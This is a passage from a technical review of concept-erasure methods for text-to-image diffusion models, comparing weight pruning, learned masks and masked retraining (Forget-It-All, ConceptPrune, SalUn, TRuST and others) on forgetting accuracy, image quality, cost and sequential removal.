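With one concept, every selected weight has a count of 1, which reaches the threshold, so the rule taken literally spares the entire mask and prunes nothing. Deng and colleagues can't be applying it that way, because they report that a single concept such as "naked" is enough to remove explicit content. Their code presumably skips the count when there is only one mask, although they recommend α = 0.6 for this task too.

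With two concepts, any α above 0.5 gives a threshold of 2, so the rule spares exactly the weights that the two masks share. That is reasonable for unrelated concepts such as golf balls and churches. But the paper's list of explicit concepts consists of "naked" and "sexual", and the weights that respond to both words are presumably the ones that produce nudity. The rule would keep those and prune only the weights that appear in one mask but not the other. Lowering α to 0.5 doesn't help, since the threshold becomes 1 and nothing is pruned. Adding a synonym could therefore make the removal weaker than it would be with either word alone. Deng and colleagues don't say what happens when both words are on the list.

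The same problem probably explains why styles need a higher α than objects. Forgetting is stable for the ten objects at any α from 0.6 up, but the five artists need at least 0.8. Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso, Da Vinci and Dali were all painters, so their masks should share weights that make a picture look painted. A weight is spared if it is in at least three of the five masks at 0.6, or at least four at 0.8. At 0.6, the model apparently keeps too much of what the styles have in common.

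Even at 0.8, Forget-It-All removed two of the five styles slightly less well than the plain union in *ConceptPrune*. Its CLIP scores, where lower is better, were 28.1 against 27.9 for Van Gogh and 26.4 against 25.3 for Monet. The two styles are close enough that, according to Chavhan and colleagues, an earlier method that removed Van Gogh's also removed Monet's. Sparing shared weights may have protected what the styles have in common, but the result may also be a coincidence, since the two pruning methods select weights differently and Forget-It-All did better on the other three painters.

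The right α depends on how similar the targets are to each other. Deng and colleagues say a few trial runs are enough to find it.

### What sparing recovers

Deng and colleagues tested the rule on the ten Imagenette classes and separately counted how many weights it spares at each setting. The shares in the fourth column are calculated from those counts and the total of 207,571 selected weights.

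| α | Masks needed to be spared | Weights spared | Share of selected weights (%) | Forgetting accuracy (%) | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain union | – | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 28.32 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 127 | 0.06 | 1.7 | 29.12 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 500 | 0.24 | – | – |
| 0.6 | 6 | 1,348 | 0.65 | 1.9 | 29.46 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2,853 | 1.4 | – | – |
| 0.4 | 4 | 6,014 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 29.78 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 42,562 | 20.5 | – | – |

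The plain union lowers the CLIP score by 3.1 points from the unedited model's 31.42. Sparing at α = 0.6 recovers 1.14 of those points and raises forgetting accuracy by only 0.3 points. At α = 0.4, the model starts to draw the removed objects again. Forgetting accuracy is 3.0 to 3.5 points higher than at α = 0.6 in each of the ten classes, which is consistent with the additional spared weights being shared by all ten.

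Concept-agnostic weights help in removing several concepts, and Deng and colleagues conclude that they are vital. But nearly two thirds of the damage remains, so most of it must come from weights in fewer than six masks.

In this test, the plain union of Forget-It-All's masks, without sparing, already lowers forgetting accuracy to 1.6 percent, compared with 7.3 percent for *ConceptPrune*, so the better removal comes entirely from how Forget-It-All scores and selects weights. Sparing accounts for about three quarters of the improvement in CLIP score over *ConceptPrune*, from 27.93 to 29.46.

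The percentages that Deng and colleagues print beside the counts don't share a denominator. Dividing a count by its percentage implies a total of 6.7 million weights in one row and 3.1 million in another. Ratios between the counts avoid this problem. An FFN-2 matrix in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 3.1 million weights on average, so the counts may be averages per layer. In that case the whole network would have about 16 times as many spared weights, and the union would cover 6 to 7 percent of FFN-2.

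Only 20.5 percent of the selected weights are in two or more masks, which supports the idea that different objects depend largely on different weights. But the overlap is far greater than chance would produce. Deng and colleagues recommend selecting 0.7 percent of each layer's weights for seven of the classes and 3 percent for the other three. If the masks were random samples of those sizes, about 6 percent of the selected weights would be in two or more masks, and we would expect no weight to be in six masks.

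The most widely shared weights seem to matter most. Sparing the 127 weights that are in at least eight masks raises the CLIP score by 0.80. Sparing the next 1,221 raises it by another 0.34, and sparing the 4,666 after those adds 0.32. Per weight, the first group has more than 20 times the effect of the second.

This pattern may simply reflect the size of the weight and the strength of its input, which are both part of the saliency score. A large weight on a very active neuron can exceed the threshold for many concepts, and removing it will disturb the image considerably whatever it represents. The count would then be an indirect way of finding large weights.

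A control could settle this, but Deng and colleagues report none. The simplest would spare 1,348 weights drawn at random from the union. The rule would probably beat it easily, because sparing a random 0.65 percent of them should hardly change anything. A more informative control would spare the 1,348 selected weights with the greatest magnitude or the highest scores, regardless of how many masks contain them. If the CLIP score rose just as much, counting the masks that contain each weight would add no useful information.

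### Shared by the targets or needed for everything else

Forget-It-All counts masks only over the concepts on the removal list, but uses those counts to draw a conclusion about everything not on the list. Whether this works depends on which concepts are listed together.

Imagenette contains only one dog breed, the English springer. A weight that helps to draw dogs of every breed is likely to be in the springer mask and in none of the other nine, so its count is 1 and the rule prunes it. Four fifths of the selected weights are in a single mask, but they aren't necessarily specific to a single object. Some weights in the springer mask may be needed for every dog the model is supposed to keep, and the count doesn't distinguish them from weights that are specific to springers.

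Now suppose the list has six dog breeds and four unrelated objects. The general dog weight has a count of 6, so at α = 0.6 the rule spares it, although it would prune the same weight if the owner wanted to remove only one breed.

The concepts most at risk are those close to a target, and the count gives the least information about them. Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, removed the style "Abstractionism" and tested how well the model still produced other styles. The more similar a style's name was to "Abstractionism" in the text encoder, the less well the model retained that style. They retrained the model instead of pruning it, and they trace the interference to the cross-attention keys and values, which pruning FFN-2 doesn't change. But Chavhan and colleagues found that removing springers also removed a few related breeds, which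 suggests that pruning puts similar concepts at risk too.

An alternative is to measure importance directly on what the model should keep. Liao and colleagues do this with 20 varied prompts, but only for weights needed in nearly every image. *SIMU* (2025), a method for removing knowledge from language models, identifies "dual neurons" (whole units, in this case) that are active on both the text to forget and the text to keep. OLMo-1B has 32,768 of the relevant neurons. The mask contained 1,768 of them when restricted to forget-only neurons and 14,968 when it included dual neurons.

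*SIMU* uses masks that include dual neurons for its main results, and concludes that excluding shared neurons too aggressively may be a mistake, which Deng and colleagues' reasoning wouldn't predict. A likely reason is that too little of the unwanted knowledge sits in neurons that do nothing else. The finding doesn't carry over directly to pruning, because *SIMU* updates the selected neurons, and an updated neuron can still help the model with the text to keep, while a zeroed neuron can't.

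*GRACE* (2026), which removes concepts from image models with small add-on modules, also compares the targets with each other but interprets overlap differently. For each concept $m$ it finds $K_m$ perpendicular directions in a layer's activity that are sensitive to the concept, and puts them in a matrix $V_m$. The overlap of two concepts is

$$O_{mn} = \frac{\|V_m^{\top} V_n\|_F^2}{\min(K_m, K_n)},$$

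which is 0 if the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 if one set lies within the other. Where concepts overlap, the method weakens each concept's edit so that their sum doesn't change the same features twice. In Forget-It-All, overlap is a sign that a weight is generally useful and should be left alone. In *GRACE*, it is a sign of redundancy, and the shared part still gets edited. For "naked" and "sexual", the second interpretation looks much safer.

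Forget-It-All could take kept concepts into account with little extra computing time. Deng and colleagues found that the time grows in proportion to the number of concepts, reaching 339 seconds for 30. Masks for 20 kept concepts, including the nearest neighbors of each target, would therefore add less than four minutes. One could then spare a weight because the model uses it to generate dogs, if dogs are a kept concept, instead of guessing from golf balls and churches which weights to spare. Neither of the two pruning papers tries this.

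### Removing concepts one at a time

In practice, a model's owner won't have the full list of concepts to remove at the start. One artist may object this month and another the next, so each later removal starts from a model that has already been edited.

Lee and colleagues tested this on a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned to draw 60 styles and 20 objects reliably. Using two methods that retrain the model, they removed 12 styles one after another and, in a separate run, 12 objects. Both methods worked well for the first request. After further requests, the removed concepts stayed gone, but the model quickly lost the concepts it was meant to keep. After twelve removals with the weaker method, it no longer produced meaningful pictures. Removing all the concepts together from the original model preserved the remaining ones much better, but every new request meant starting over with the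 whole list.

They attribute the collapse to drift, the distance between the edited weights $\theta^{*}$ and the original ones $\theta$. If $L$ is the model's loss on the concepts to keep, with gradient $\nabla L$ and second derivatives $H$ at the original weights, a second-order approximation gives

$$|L(\theta^{*}) - L(\theta)| \le \|\nabla L\|\,\|\theta^{*}-\theta\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\|H\|\,\|\theta^{*}-\theta\|^2.$$

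Small drift therefore limits the damage, at least near the original weights, where the approximation holds. Drift grew quickly when concepts were removed in sequence and stayed almost flat when they were removed together. Extra training doesn't explain the difference, because in a follow-up where both procedures had used 2,100 training steps by the sixth concept, sequential removal had still caused much more drift.

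Zeroing weights limits drift in a way that retraining doesn't. If $M$ is the set of pruned weights, then

$$\|\theta^{*}-\theta\|^2 = \sum_{j \in M} w_j^2.$$

The union of the masks zeroes each weight once, however many concepts select it, while retraining can change the same weight further with every request. If the owner computes every mask on the original model, the order of the requests doesn't affect the union. This resembles the best of the general remedies that Lee and colleagues tried, which was to edit the original model separately for each concept and then merge the results. But merging averages the edits, and Lee and colleagues found that a partly applied edit often does nothing until it passes a certain strength, when the concept suddenly disappears. Masks avoid this problem because they set the selected weights fully to zero.

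Computing each new mask on the pruned model would lose part of this advantage. A pruned weight has a score of zero, so *ConceptPrune* would fill its quota for each row from the remaining weights. If the second request were a close synonym of the first, a mask computed on the original model would add almost nothing to the union, but one computed on the pruned model could remove another set of strong connections.

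Forget-It-All's rule has a different problem when requests arrive in sequence, because both the count and the threshold can change with each request. Take a weight that is in the masks for the first, fourth and fifth requests, with α = 0.6. After four requests its count is 2 and the threshold is 3, so it is pruned. The fifth request raises its count to 3, so it is spared and the owner has to restore its original value. That might bring back a little of the first concept. If a sixth request doesn't involve the weight, the threshold rises to 4 and the weight is pruned again. The owner can make these changes by keeping the original model and every mask, but can't update copies that other people have already downloaded.

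No one has tested these arguments about pruning on removal requests that arrive over time. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has the longest sequences, removing 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 one by one, but none of the methods it compares zeroes weights. Four of them recalculate cross-attention values with a formula, and the table shows three of these: UCE, the later SPEED, and the paper's own method, CEASE. Wu, Lu and colleagues judged the pictures by whether a vision-language model could name the person shown.

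| Method | Removed celebrities recognized (%) | Kept celebrities recognized (%) | CLIP score, ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.0 | 70.6 | 26.52 |
| UCE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.15 |
| SPEED | 0.3 | 54.4 | 22.14 |
| CEASE | 3.5 | 65.9 | 26.24 |

The CLIP scores here are on a different scale from those of Deng and colleagues, who measured 31.34 for the same unedited model. UCE has perfect forgetting accuracy here because the edited model is broken. In Deng and colleagues' test, it removed ten objects at once and still scored 29.25, down from 31.42 before editing. Because the two tests also removed different numbers of concepts, they don't show how much of the collapse comes from editing in sequence.

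Wu and colleagues trace the damage to two sources. Every edit redirects a celebrity to the same replacement, "person", so small disturbances to that word accumulate. The edits also push the layer's output in overlapping directions, and a hundred edits form 4,950 pairs that can reinforce each other. CEASE holds "person" fixed and steers each new edit away from directions that earlier edits used. Holding "person" fixed accounts for most of the improvement, raising the CLIP score from 22.14 to 26.23 on its own. Pruning has no replacement word, so the first problem shouldn't arise, but zeroed weights can still reinforce each other's effects.

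SPEED is built to leave a list of kept concepts almost unchanged at every edit, but its results show the risk of relying on such a list. The CLIP score for kept celebrities fell only from 31.66 to 30.28, while the score on ordinary captions fell by more than four points. Sparing the weights that listed concepts depend on would have the same weakness, because weights that matter only to unlisted concepts could still be pruned.

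### Fifty concepts

To test how far the masks can be combined, Deng and colleagues added 40 common ImageNet classes, including zebras, bicycles, toasters and pizza, to the original ten and removed up to 50 at once. Image quality declined as more classes were removed, though more slowly with Forget-It-All than with the other methods. They judged FID and CLIP score acceptable for up to 45 objects. They expect worse results with hundreds of concepts, since more concepts require more pruning, and suggest combining the method with fine-tuning at that scale.

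Forgetting improved as the list grew from ten concepts to fifty for Forget-It-All, UCE and *ConceptPrune*, but for none of the others. In a pruned model, each additional mask also cuts weights that earlier targets use, so removing lemons can make golf balls harder to draw. General damage to the model also increases measured forgetting, because a classifier is less likely to recognize a golf ball in a poor picture. Some of the improvement in forgetting is therefore probably due to the loss in image quality.

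A long list also makes the sparing rule more demanding. At α = 0.6 and 50 concepts, a weight has to be in 30 masks to be spared. Nine of the 50 classes are animals, so a weight used only for animals can be in at most nine masks, and the rule will prune it along with the weights for zebras. The same goes for weights used only for vehicles or only for food. The rule spares only weights that respond to most objects of any kind, so the model's ability to draw an animal that isn't on the list depends on how much it relies on weights that none of the nine masks selected.

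## Zeroing, learning or retraining the selected weights

ConceptPrune and Forget-It-All set the marked weights to zero without further training. Other methods use training, either to find better weights to zero or to give the marked weights new values. Training usually takes longer, but it can account for how weights interact and teach the model what to draw instead of the removed concept.

### Computing costs

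Deng and colleagues measured the processor time and peak memory that eight methods need to remove one concept.

| Method | How it changes the model | Processor hours | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Formula for cross-attention weights | 0.017 | 6.8 |
| Forget-It-All | Zeroing | 0.024 | 6.9 |
| *ConceptPrune* | Zeroing | 0.085 | 7.8 |
| ESD | Fine-tuning | 0.117 | 13.1 |
| Forget-Me-Not | Fine-tuning | 1.43 | 19.4 |
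| MACE | Fine-tuning and a formula | 1.94 | 10.4 |
| SPM | Training a small add-on module | 21.2 | 20.0 |
| AC | Fine-tuning | 24.7 | 27.0 |

Forget-It-All is about a thousand times faster than AC (Ablating Concepts) but only five times faster than ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which takes seven minutes. UCE is slightly faster than either pruning method, so zeroing isn't the only fast option.

The times for the training methods are rough. Deng and colleagues found ESD about 200 times faster than AC. Mansi and colleagues found it slower, measuring 2.5 hours for ESD and one hour for AC, on a processor that is generally faster than the one Deng and colleagues used. The two groups probably trained for different numbers of steps, and only the largest gaps in the table are meaningful.

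The table's figures for Forget-It-All are also much higher than the 11 seconds and 3 GB that Deng and colleagues report elsewhere. Stopping each image after the ten scored denoising steps, instead of finishing all 50, would explain much of the difference in time, but they don't say whether the two measurements differ in this way.

### Learning which weights to zero

Yang, Cao and Xu (2024), in *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, also zero weights, but they train the mask instead of computing it from a score. They multiply the original weights $\theta^*$ by a mask $M$ and adjust $M$ to lower the loss

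$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon_{\theta^*\odot M}(x_t, c, t) - y\right\|^2\right].$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the model's estimate of the noise, $c$ is a prompt with the concept, and $y$ is the estimate that the edited model should give instead. They take $y$ from existing fine-tuning methods. With ESD, it is

$$y = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, \varnothing, t) - \left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, \varnothing, t)\right],$$

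where $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt. The bracket is the change that the concept makes to the estimate, and ESD applies that change in reverse. With AC, $y$ is the estimate for a related harmless prompt, such as "A cute little cat" when the concept is Grumpy Cat.

A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, so Yang and colleagues train a smooth version of it:

$$M_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10m_j}}.$$

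Every $m_j$ starts at 1, so at first $M_j$ is almost exactly 1 and the model is practically unchanged. After 250 training steps with ESD's target, or 1,000 with AC's, the method zeroes the weights whose $M_j$ has fallen to 0.5 or below and restores the others to their original values.

Learning a mask is closely related to gradient scoring. By the chain rule, the gradient for $m_j$ at the first step is proportional to $w_j\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial w_j$, which is the product SNIP uses, with its sign kept. A scoring method would rank the weights by this number once and prune them. Training recomputes it at every step with some of the weights already partly switched off, so the final mask reflects interactions between weights that a single estimate misses.

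The learned masks remove concepts well, though they cover only about 0.001 percent of the weights. That is roughly 10,000 weights if the percentage refers to the whole U-Net, while *ConceptPrune* zeroes at least half a million. With ESD's training target, the mask reduced the number of exposed body regions on the I2P prompts from 817 to 19, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 122. FID was 13.60 with the mask, 14.32 with fine-tuning and 14.64 for the unedited model. The mask also did better than fine-tuning with AC's target (140 regions compared with 227). For objects, the mask and ESD's fine-tuning differed by at most two percentage points.

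In the ESD comparison, both versions use the same target and the same layers. Fine-tuning could in principle reach the same zeros, so its weaker result must come from the training procedure. Fine-tuning likely does worse because it changes many weights slightly, while the mask sets a few to zero. Yang and colleagues chose pruning because they expected unusual prompts to undo small weight changes more easily than pruning.

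Some of the benefit may not depend on finding the right weights. Zeroing the smallest 10 percent of all weights, either before or after fine-tuning with ESD, also removed nudity better than ESD alone, although the learned mask did better still with far fewer zeros.

For Van Gogh's style, the mask could change only cross-attention, and most of the zeroed weights were in the value matrices. A style classifier no longer placed Van Gogh among its top three guesses for any of the 50 test prompts, while ESD had a success rate of 84 percent. The masked model's FID was 15.08. Zeroing can therefore work in cross-attention when training chooses the weights, so the poor results that Chavhan and colleagues and Deng and colleagues got in cross-attention must come at least partly from their scores.

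Yang and colleagues had less success with whole neurons. They fine-tuned a model with ESD, found the neuron in each layer whose activity had changed most, and switched it off. This removed the concept better than ESD did, but FID rose from 14.32 to 17.31. They suspect that these neurons also serve other concepts. The comparison doesn't settle whether neurons are too coarse a unit to prune, because they chose the neurons by an activity score but selected the weights through training.

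### Learned masks in FLUX

In *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained masks over whole neurons in FLUX.1-schnell, a 12-billion-parameter version of FLUX that generates images in a few steps. Their method compares only finished images, whereas most removal methods compare noise estimates at individual steps.

Let $F_\theta(x_T, c)$ be the image that a model with weights $\theta$ produces from starting noise $x_T$ and prompt $c$, and let $\theta'$ be the original weights. The loss has two parts:

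$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{c \in C_R}\left\|F_\theta(x_T,c) - F_{\theta'}(x_T,\varnothing)\right\|^2 + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{c \in C_N}\left\|F_\theta(x_T,c) - F_{\theta'}(x_T,c)\right\|^2.$$

The first part pulls the edited model's image for prompts with the concept, $C_R$, toward the image the original model generates from the same noise with no prompt. The second part keeps the edited model's image for neutral prompts, $C_N$, close to the original's. The weight $\beta$ is 0.01 by default, and raising it favors preservation over removal.

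Zhang and colleagues derive the first part from the aim that nobody can infer the concept from the image. By Bayes' rule, an image gives no information about whether $c$ was in the prompt if images made with $c$ have the same distribution as images made without any prompt. They measure the gap between the two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the outputs are Gaussian with a small fixed variance, and the edit barely changes what the model generates without a prompt, the squared difference is an upper bound on that divergence, up to a constant factor.

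The loss is less minimal than the paper's title suggests, because its first part pulls the whole picture, not just the target concept, toward the image for an empty prompt. One training prompt, for example, puts the target character on a rainy city street with neon signs. The loss pulls the street toward the empty-prompt image too, and only the neutral prompts protect the model's ability to draw streets. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping only prompts that produce a consistent background and a distinct foreground. A detector found nudity in 64 percent of the unedited model's images, 28 percent after removal without this filter and 4 percent after removal with it.

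Training on finished images means passing the gradient back through every generation step. To save memory, the method stores only the output of each step and recomputes the rest when needed. This allowed 400 steps of training on a single H100 processor. The code can't yet spread training over several processors, so whole neurons were masked instead of single weights.

A vision-language model then checked whether the images still showed the target. SSIM measures how similar two images are in structure and equals 1 when they are identical. Here it compares the edited model's images with the original model's.

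| Target | Recognized before (%) | Recognized after (%) | CLIP score | FID | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate objects | 100 | 43 | 0.29 | 43.6 | 0.45 |
| Copyrighted characters | 100 | 10 | 0.31 | 44.4 | 0.51 |
| Art styles | 37 | 1 | 0.30 | 41.5 | 0.41 |

The unedited model has a CLIP score of 0.31 and an FID of 40.4, so editing reduced ordinary image quality only a little. An SSIM of around 0.45 still means that many pictures changed noticeably, although most of the other methods compared scored lower. A CLIP score of 0.31 corresponds to 31 on the scale used for Stable Diffusion. The FIDs are much higher than those for Stable Diffusion because Zhang and colleagues used only 5,000 prompts, from a different dataset.

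The result for styles looks best, but recognition started at only 37 percent, and Zhang and colleagues think FLUX already lacked many of these styles. The result for characters is stronger. The objects were guns, knives and drugs, and no other method got recognition of them below 78 percent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the objects' small size. Their loss function may add to the difficulty because it weights every part of the picture equally, and a knife covers few pixels.

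The choice of layer also worked out differently than in Stable Diffusion.

| Masked layers in FLUX | Nudity detected (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 58 | 65.3 |
| Attention | 34 | 43.4 |
| Normalization | 28 | 49.5 |
| Feed-forward and normalization | 4 | 41.3 |

Masking only feed-forward neurons was the worst option for both removal and quality. Oddly, adding the normalization layers repaired most of the damage, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain why. The test masked whole neurons for one concept, so pruning single weights in FLUX's feed-forward layers could still work. But the result doesn't support the idea that FFN-2's advantage carries over to FLUX.

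The masks need little data. With one prompt containing the concept, the detector still found nudity in 41 percent of images, but with 20 prompts it found nudity in 4 percent. The rate was still falling at 20 prompts, and Zhang and colleagues stopped there to save computation.

### Retraining a fixed set of weights

SalUn, from 2023, is the method that later work on retraining marked weights builds on. Fan and colleagues removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in four steps:

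1. They generated 800 images from "a photo of a nude person" and 800 from "a photo of a person wearing clothes".
2. They computed SalUn's gradient mask, which covers half the weights, once, from the nude images.
3. They trained the model to treat the nude prompt like the clothed one.
4. At every training step, they multiplied the gradient by the mask, so the unmarked half never changed.

With $c$ as the nude prompt and $c'$ as the clothed one, the training loss is

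$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t|c') - \epsilon_\theta(x_t|c)\right\|^2 + \beta\,\ell_{\text{MSE}}(\theta; D_r).$$

The second term is the ordinary denoising loss on the images to keep, $D_r$, which in this case are the clothed ones.

For Imagenette objects, Fan and colleagues replaced the target with a different class. When one class was removed at a time, a classifier recognized the removed class in only 0.2 percent of images on average. When Deng and colleagues used SalUn to remove all ten classes, recognition averaged 23.2 percent and was 92.2 percent for tench. If every class has to be removed, replacing one with another can retrain the model to draw a class it had already forgotten, which may be what happened with tench.

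SalUn needs a large mask. Fan and colleagues varied the share of weights that training could change in a small diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. At 10 percent, the model still generated airplanes. At 90 percent, it stopped generating them, but its other images got worse. Yang and colleagues' masks covered 0.001 percent of the weights in a much larger model. SalUn may need to change more weights because retraining changes each one only slightly.

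The best numerical evidence that the mask helps comes from image classifiers. Fan and colleagues made a classifier forget a random tenth of its training photos and compared it with one retrained from scratch without them. Training on random labels for those photos left an average gap of 7.15 points between the two classifiers over four measures. Restricting the same training to the marked weights cut the gap to 1.15 points. Another version had no fixed mask and penalized the total change to the weights, so the weights that change are determined during training. It left a gap of 2.19 points.

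### Changing the mask during training

SalUn computes its mask on the original model, although training then changes half the weights. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Sculpting Memory*, update the mask as they train. They first add up each weight's gradients over a warm-up period and mark the highest totals. Gradients with opposite signs cancel in this sum, which favors weights that training keeps pushing in one direction. Every few steps, they drop part of the mask and replace it with unmarked weights that have high totals, so its size stays constant. The share they replace at step $t$ is

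$$\tau = \frac{r_m}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{t\pi}{T_{\text{end}}}\right),$$

which falls from $r_m$ at the start to half of that midway through training and zero at the end.

Li and colleagues' loss also specifies what the model should draw instead of the concept, which zeroing can't do. Each target has a broader or opposite category, such as "fish" for tench and "fully clothed" for naked. One part of the loss brings the noise estimate for the target close to the estimate for that category, and another keeps the category's estimate accurate. When removing several classes in sequence, they save the model after each removal and add a third part to the loss that keeps the next version close to the saved one.

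After ten removals, a classifier still recognized the targets in 8.4 percent of images on average. Garbage trucks were the hardest to remove, at 41 percent. With a fixed mask, the average was 17.5 percent. In a separate three-class test, fixing the mask raised the average from 9.3 to 19.4 percent. Li and colleagues don't give CLIP scores for the fixed masks, so it is unclear whether the better removal without them reduced image quality.

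Tests of different mask sizes suggest that a changing mask does more than let training reach more weights in total. Li and colleagues tried sparsities of 20, 50 and 80 percent in cross-attention, and removal was best at 50 percent, so allowing more weights to change didn't improve it. When they applied the masks to the whole U-Net instead, recognition fell to 2 percent or less, but the CLIP score dropped below 20, indicating that the images no longer matched their prompts.

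Retraining did not beat zeroing in these tests. *Forget-It-All* reached 1.9 percent on the same ten classes, but in Stable Diffusion 1.5 rather than 1.4. On the I2P prompts, *Forget-It-All* left 32 exposed regions and *Sculpting Memory* left 47, both from a starting count of 743 in version 1.4. The two papers share several authors, but the main comparisons in *Forget-It-All* omit the earlier *Sculpting Memory*.

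### Recomputing the mask at every step

TRuST computes a new mask before every training step. Mansi and colleagues justify this with a plot showing that the number of weights marked by SalUn's criterion changes after every step.

That is weaker evidence than it sounds. SalUn's usual threshold, the median, would always select half the weights, so this count must come from a different threshold. With a fixed threshold, the count would rise and fall with the overall size of the gradients, even if the ranking of the weights never changed. Denoising gradients also depend on the random noise in each calculation. Computing several masks on an unchanged model and measuring their overlap would show how much of the shift comes from training.

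The tests with SalUn++, a version of SalUn that recomputes its mask at every step, are more convincing. SalUn++ needed 900 steps to remove a concept, compared with 1,300 for SalUn, and did less damage to other concepts. But the total time rose from two hours to six, because each step took about 24 seconds instead of 5.5. Recomputing the mask would save time only if it reduced the number of steps much further.

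TRuST does, although it also changes the score and the loss. Mansi and colleagues propose two losses, each with an added term that preserves other concepts. Concept Sensitivity Reduction shrinks the gradient of the noise estimate with respect to the weights, so the estimate depends less on them. It took 60 steps and 15 minutes. Concept Influence Penalty reduces the number of marked weights, and took 100 steps and 43 minutes.

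As written, the second loss can't guide training. A small change to the weights usually leaves the number of marked weights the same, so the count's gradient is zero. Since the method does remove concepts, the code presumably uses a smooth substitute for the count.

The ablations show a trade-off between mask size and training length. Here $\xi$ is the number of standard deviations in TRuST's threshold, normally 2.

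| $\xi$ | Marked "concept neurons" | Average of removal and preservation (%) | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 93.4 | 70 |
| 2 | 15 | 100 | 110 |
| 3 | 7 | 100 | 300 |

Without the preservation term, removing "dog" damaged images of cats but not of mountains or rocks. To test whether preservation covers only the concepts used in training, the researchers split 80 everyday concepts into two halves and trained with one. After 50 steps, the CLIP score fell from 31.0 to 30.5 for the half used in training and from 30.9 to 30.7 for the other. Preservation therefore seems to extend to concepts not used in training, at least for common objects.

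With ten concepts to remove, removal accuracy dropped to 90.6 percent, while accuracy on the concepts to keep was 97.2 percent. The ten included broad categories such as violence and hate, which are probably harder to remove than a specific object such as a golf ball.

### Undoing a removal

Anyone can undo all of these edits by copying the original weights back, and those of Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1-schnell are public. The methods differ more in whether an owner can restore one concept without the others, for instance after reaching an agreement with an artist. With separate masks computed on the original model, the owner restores the weights that only this artist's mask selects. The masks take little space, since a list of 10,000 positions fits in about 40 kilobytes. With sequential retraining, each removal builds on the earlier ones, so restoring the third of ten concepts means going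 back to the model as it was after the second removal and repeating the last seven.

Researchers could also combine zeroing with a short round of retraining to repair the damage from pruning. Zhang and colleagues wanted to fine-tune after masking, but their code didn't allow it. Deng and colleagues suggested combining the two methods but haven't tested this.

| Option | Cost | Data | Undoing it | Concepts removed together |
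|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing by score (Deng and colleagues) | 11 seconds to 1.4 minutes per concept | 10 generated images per prompt type | Restore one concept's weights | Up to 50 |
| Learned weight mask (Yang and colleagues) | 250 or 1,000 training steps | Concept prompts, plus a related prompt with AC | Restore one concept's weights | 1 |
| Learned neuron mask (Zhang and colleagues) | 400 training steps on one H100 | 20 concept prompts, plus ordinary captions | Switch the neurons back on | Apparently 1 |
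| Retraining with a fixed mask (Fan and colleagues) | About 2 hours on one A100 | 1,600 generated images for nudity | Restore the marked half | 1, or 10 with poor removal |
| Retraining with a changing mask (Li and colleagues) | One training run per class | Images of the target and its broader category | Return to a saved version and repeat later removals | 10 |
| Retraining with a new mask at every step (Mansi and colleagues) | 15 to 43 minutes on one A100 | 350 images | Return to a saved version | 10 |

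## When one weight serves several concepts

Pruning can remove a concept without damaging others only if the pruned weights contribute little to anything else. ConceptPrune and Forget-It-All compare prompts to find such weights, but no comparison could find them if the network used the same weights for unrelated concepts. Research on small networks gives reason to expect some sharing of this kind.

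### Superposition

Some neurons respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats and programming tokens. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a golf ball. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five features in two hidden values. When the features were usually present together, the networks kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, the networks kept all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

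Three features in two neurons are enough to show the problem for pruning. Suppose the neurons have these activities:

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 1 | 0 |
| Church | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Fish | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The rows are three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. To detect a feature, the next layer multiplies the two neurons' activities by that feature's row, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. A picture of a fish gives 1 for fish and −0.5 for each of the others, which becomes 0. Two neurons can therefore distinguish three features, as long as the features rarely appear together, because a picture with both a fish and a golf ball gives only 0.5 for each.

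Zeroing a neuron has these effects on what the next layer detects:

| Neuron zeroed | Golf ball picture | Church picture | Fish picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Golf ball 1 | Church 1 | Fish 1 |
| Neuron 1 | Nothing | Church 0.75 | Fish 0.75 |
| Neuron 2 | Golf ball 1 | Church 0.25, fish 0.25 | Church 0.25, fish 0.25 |

To remove the fish, someone would choose neuron 2, where the fish signal is strongest. That leaves a quarter of the fish signal, and the next layer can no longer distinguish a fish from a church.

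Pruning single weights avoids this problem in the toy network only because one of the network's outputs stands for fish. Zeroing the two weights that feed that output removes the fish and leaves the other features alone. FFN-2 adds its outputs to the residual stream, a running total that later layers read. Elhage and colleagues give the residual stream as an example of a representation whose individual entries have no reason to match features. The nonlinear function that acts on the hidden neurons feeding FFN-2 encourages features to line up with those neurons but doesn't guarantee it. The text vectors that enter cross-attention lack this encouragement, which may be another reason why zeroing weights works better in FFN-2.

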